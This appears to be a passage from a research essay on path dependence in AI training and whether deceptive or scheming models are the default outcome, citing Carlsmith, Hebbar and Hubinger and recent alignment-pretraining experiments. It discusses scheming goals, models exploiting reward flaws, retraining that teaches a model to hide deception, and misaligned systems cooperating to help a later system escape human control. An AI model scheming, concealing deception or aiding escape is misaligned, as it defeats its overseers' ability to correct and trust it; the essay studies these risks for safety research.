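Much then depends on how the possible goals are spread out. Carlsmith compares them to restaurants near a house. If ten are Mexican and a hundred are Chinese, the nearest is probably Chinese. If their locations are random and independent, the probability is 100/110, or 91%. But he adds that the argument weakens if the Chinese restaurants are all in one neighbourhood. If they shared a single random address, the probability would fall to 1/11, or 9%. Scheming goals may well be grouped like this, because any model with a short-term goal has to extend its time horizon to reach one of them.

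If an ambitious goal arises by accident, some seeds should produce it and others should not. If scheming goals are close to every starting point, all runs might produce schemers even though each took a different path. So agreement between seeds would not show that the path was irrelevant or that the outcome was safe.

### Path dependence as a choice

Kirk, commenting on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, objected to asking whether the world as a whole has high or low path dependence. If path dependence is a property of particular training processes, Kirk argued, developers can decide how much of it they want and choose a process accordingly. One respondent agreed that this makes path dependence an important point of intervention.

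In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (2023), Kirk inferred that fine-tuning the largest language models of the time was probably path-dependent. Smaller models pretrained almost to convergence had produced fine-tuned models with similar mechanisms, while those pretrained less fully had not, and the largest models stopped pretraining far from convergence. Later evidence complicates this inference, because BERT's most heavily pretrained checkpoint was the least stable on two of the five tasks that Kwok and colleagues tried.

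It is also unclear which settings a developer should change. Das and colleagues found recipes that erase the influence of the initial scale, but similar recipes still leave large differences between seeds. Making runs consistent also does not determine what kind of model they produce, since a process with no variation could produce the same deceptive model every time.

### Models that shape their own training data

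Other commenters on Hebbar and Hubinger's post predict more path dependence in future. One expects that the main safety-relevant source will be models influencing their own training data. This happens in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, but not in ordinary pretraining, where the text is the same whatever the model does. The commenter expected a similar feedback loop to develop in language models that write out their reasoning. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) also treat this two-way influence as a further challenge for any theory of how data shape models.

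The Pólya urn shows what such feedback can do. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls settles to a fixed value in every run, but that value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If no extra balls were added, the share of red draws would approach one half every time. The average over many runs is one half in both cases, so the average alone can't show whether there is feedback.

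Reinforcement learning runs do not share a fixed training set S, so no single P(f|S) can serve as Q. A developer could instead define Q over whole histories of attempts and rewards, but would then have to model how each attempt changes the next, much as a simulation of reward hacking does.

When asked about models that keep learning while in use, Hubinger replied that the situation basically does not change, because everything before the first opportunity for a catastrophic action can be counted as training. This defines where training ends, but it does not establish whether two such training histories would produce the same model.

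The feedback may also give developers a way to influence the result. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning explores possible motivations as well as actions, and that safety research has paid too little attention to steering this exploration. One existing technique is inoculation prompting, in which developers reword the training instructions to permit what the reward encourages, so that a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring is not disobeying its instructions.

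According to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, later models may pick up the behaviour of earlier ones from text that the earlier models wrote or that people wrote about them. Developers could probably counteract a specific, noticeable habit with new training data, but might find a general attitude or goal much harder to change. If models do influence their successors this way, clean models from one company are not independent draws, and a series of them justifies less confidence than the table of clean runs implies.

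An AI's motives might also change after training ends. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists the effect of an AI's reflection and deliberation as the most important thing the behavioral selection model leaves out. A guarantee about what training produces would not cover such changes.

### Early checks and interventions that last

High path dependence would help safety if it meant that early properties persist. Hebbar and Hubinger imagine a method that can check whether a model answers questions honestly, but works only below a certain level of intelligence. A developer could apply it halfway through training and rely on the honesty lasting. Hubinger adds that a model that is not yet deceptive has no reason to hide anything from interpretability tools, so inspecting it early avoids the hardest part of the problem. Retraining a model after catching it deceiving might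 only teach it to hide the deception more carefully.

These benefits come from consistency over time, not from differences between seeds, so persistence needs separate evidence. Even if ten models pass a check at the midpoint and all still show no bad behaviour at the end, up to 26% of models that pass the midpoint check could go wrong later. Hebbar and Hubinger also mention the risk that training against bad behaviour at the midpoint builds only "shallow patches" that later training erases.

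Recent experiments give conflicting results on how long the effects of early interventions last. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effects but did not remove them.

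OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging test with a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. Between pretraining and reasoning training, one version was trained on about 340 million tokens of documents, taken from Tice's project, in which AI systems behave well. Another was trained on a similar amount in which they behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, but no safety training.

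The versions still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, though by less than Tice and colleagues had found. On most chat tests, the good and bad documents led to similar scores. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. In one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour.

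Because each version was run only once, some of the differences on individual tests may be due to the random seed. OpenAI also suggests that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that adding the documents earlier, during pretraining, might have a more lasting effect. So the two experiments don't necessarily conflict.

Neither is a strict test of path dependence, because adding documents changes the training data, and a fixed posterior P(f|S) would also shift with the data. Lu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between two orders of the same text, but the safety text protected refusal better when it came last, which does not support intervening as early as possible.

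### Consistency between laboratories

Low path dependence would make one laboratory's results informative about another's. If small changes in procedure hardly affect the outcome, a safe recipe remains safe when a competitor copies it imperfectly. If they matter a lot, laboratories may have to follow the recipe exactly, especially since alignment could be more sensitive to such changes than ability is. Hebbar and Hubinger note that if alignment and ability are closely linked, a careless copy that was misaligned would also perform badly, and the laboratory would notice.

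They see another advantage in being able to design a bias on purpose. A developer might want training to favour small circuits, or computations that take few steps, because such a bias would make deception less likely. This works only if the bias determines which solution training finds. With enough path dependence, some solutions are so much easier to reach than others that no training process can come close to the intended prior.

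However, consistency makes failures coincide. Suppose twenty laboratories each train one model, and every run has a 1% chance of being bad. The expected number of bad models is 0.2 whether or not the runs are independent. If they are independent, the chance that at least one model is bad is 18%. If all twenty always turn out alike, that chance is only 1%, but then every model is bad at once.

Carlsmith is particularly worried that if AI systems have similar values by default, one could help a later system escape human control without expecting anything in return, since both would want the same things. Systems with different values would have to strike a deal, possibly with a model that does not exist yet, which he considers more speculative. Variation between runs might therefore make it harder for misaligned systems to cooperate, though it also makes each system harder to predict.

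### Arguments that deception is the default

Uncertainty about P weakens arguments that deception is the default exactly as much as it weakens arguments that deception is unlikely, because the three bounds don't require B to contain bad models. For example, suppose B is the set of non-deceptive models, and an argument shows that Q gives them a probability of one in a million. A divergence of one nat would still allow 9.5% of runs to be non-deceptive.

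In this example, we can still claim that most runs will be deceptive, or that most will be safe if the outcomes were reversed. A claim about most runs is usually far too weak for a developer who promises safety, but it may be enough for a warning about deception, which can be serious without being nearly certain.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a pessimistic argument of this type, about misalignment in general. They compare a simple but misaligned solution u with a complex but aligned solution v that fits the data slightly better. For n training examples, a result from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, gives the approximate log-odds in favour of the simple solution as

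[ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)] n + [λ(v) − λ(u)] ln n

where ℓ is the average loss and λ measures complexity. The first term is negative, because v has the lower loss, and the second is positive. Since n grows faster than ln n, the aligned solution wins once there are enough data, but the simple one can be favoured until then. If the losses differ by 0.001 and the complexities by 10, for example, the posterior prefers the misaligned solution until n reaches about 117,000.

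At n = 50,000, the log-odds in this example are about 58, or roughly 10²⁵ to 1. A modest mismatch between P and Q could not make the aligned solution likely. With a divergence of one nat, its probability would still be at most about 3%. But the argument needs a reason to think the mismatch is modest. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent does not necessarily find the most probable parameters under the posterior. They rely on the hypothesis that it shifts between solutions during training as the posterior does when data accumulate. As support, they cite small transformers that approached a simple general solution before settling on a more complex memorising one. This evidence concerns the order of stages within a run and does not show how many runs end at each solution.

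Hubinger expressed the difficulty as how many bits "underwater" developers are, where each bit doubles the odds against a good model. He suggested that a modest remedy, such as combining several models, might be enough at 10 bits, but that developers might have to redesign training from the ground up at 10,000 bits. He did not know which figure was closer to the truth.

If P and Q agree on every model to within a factor of 100 in either direction, the odds between deceptive and non-deceptive models can shift by at most a factor of 10,000, or about 13 bits. That shift could reverse a disadvantage of 10 bits but would be negligible against one of 10,000 bits. Nobody has measured either the disadvantage or the mismatch between P and Q for a large language model.
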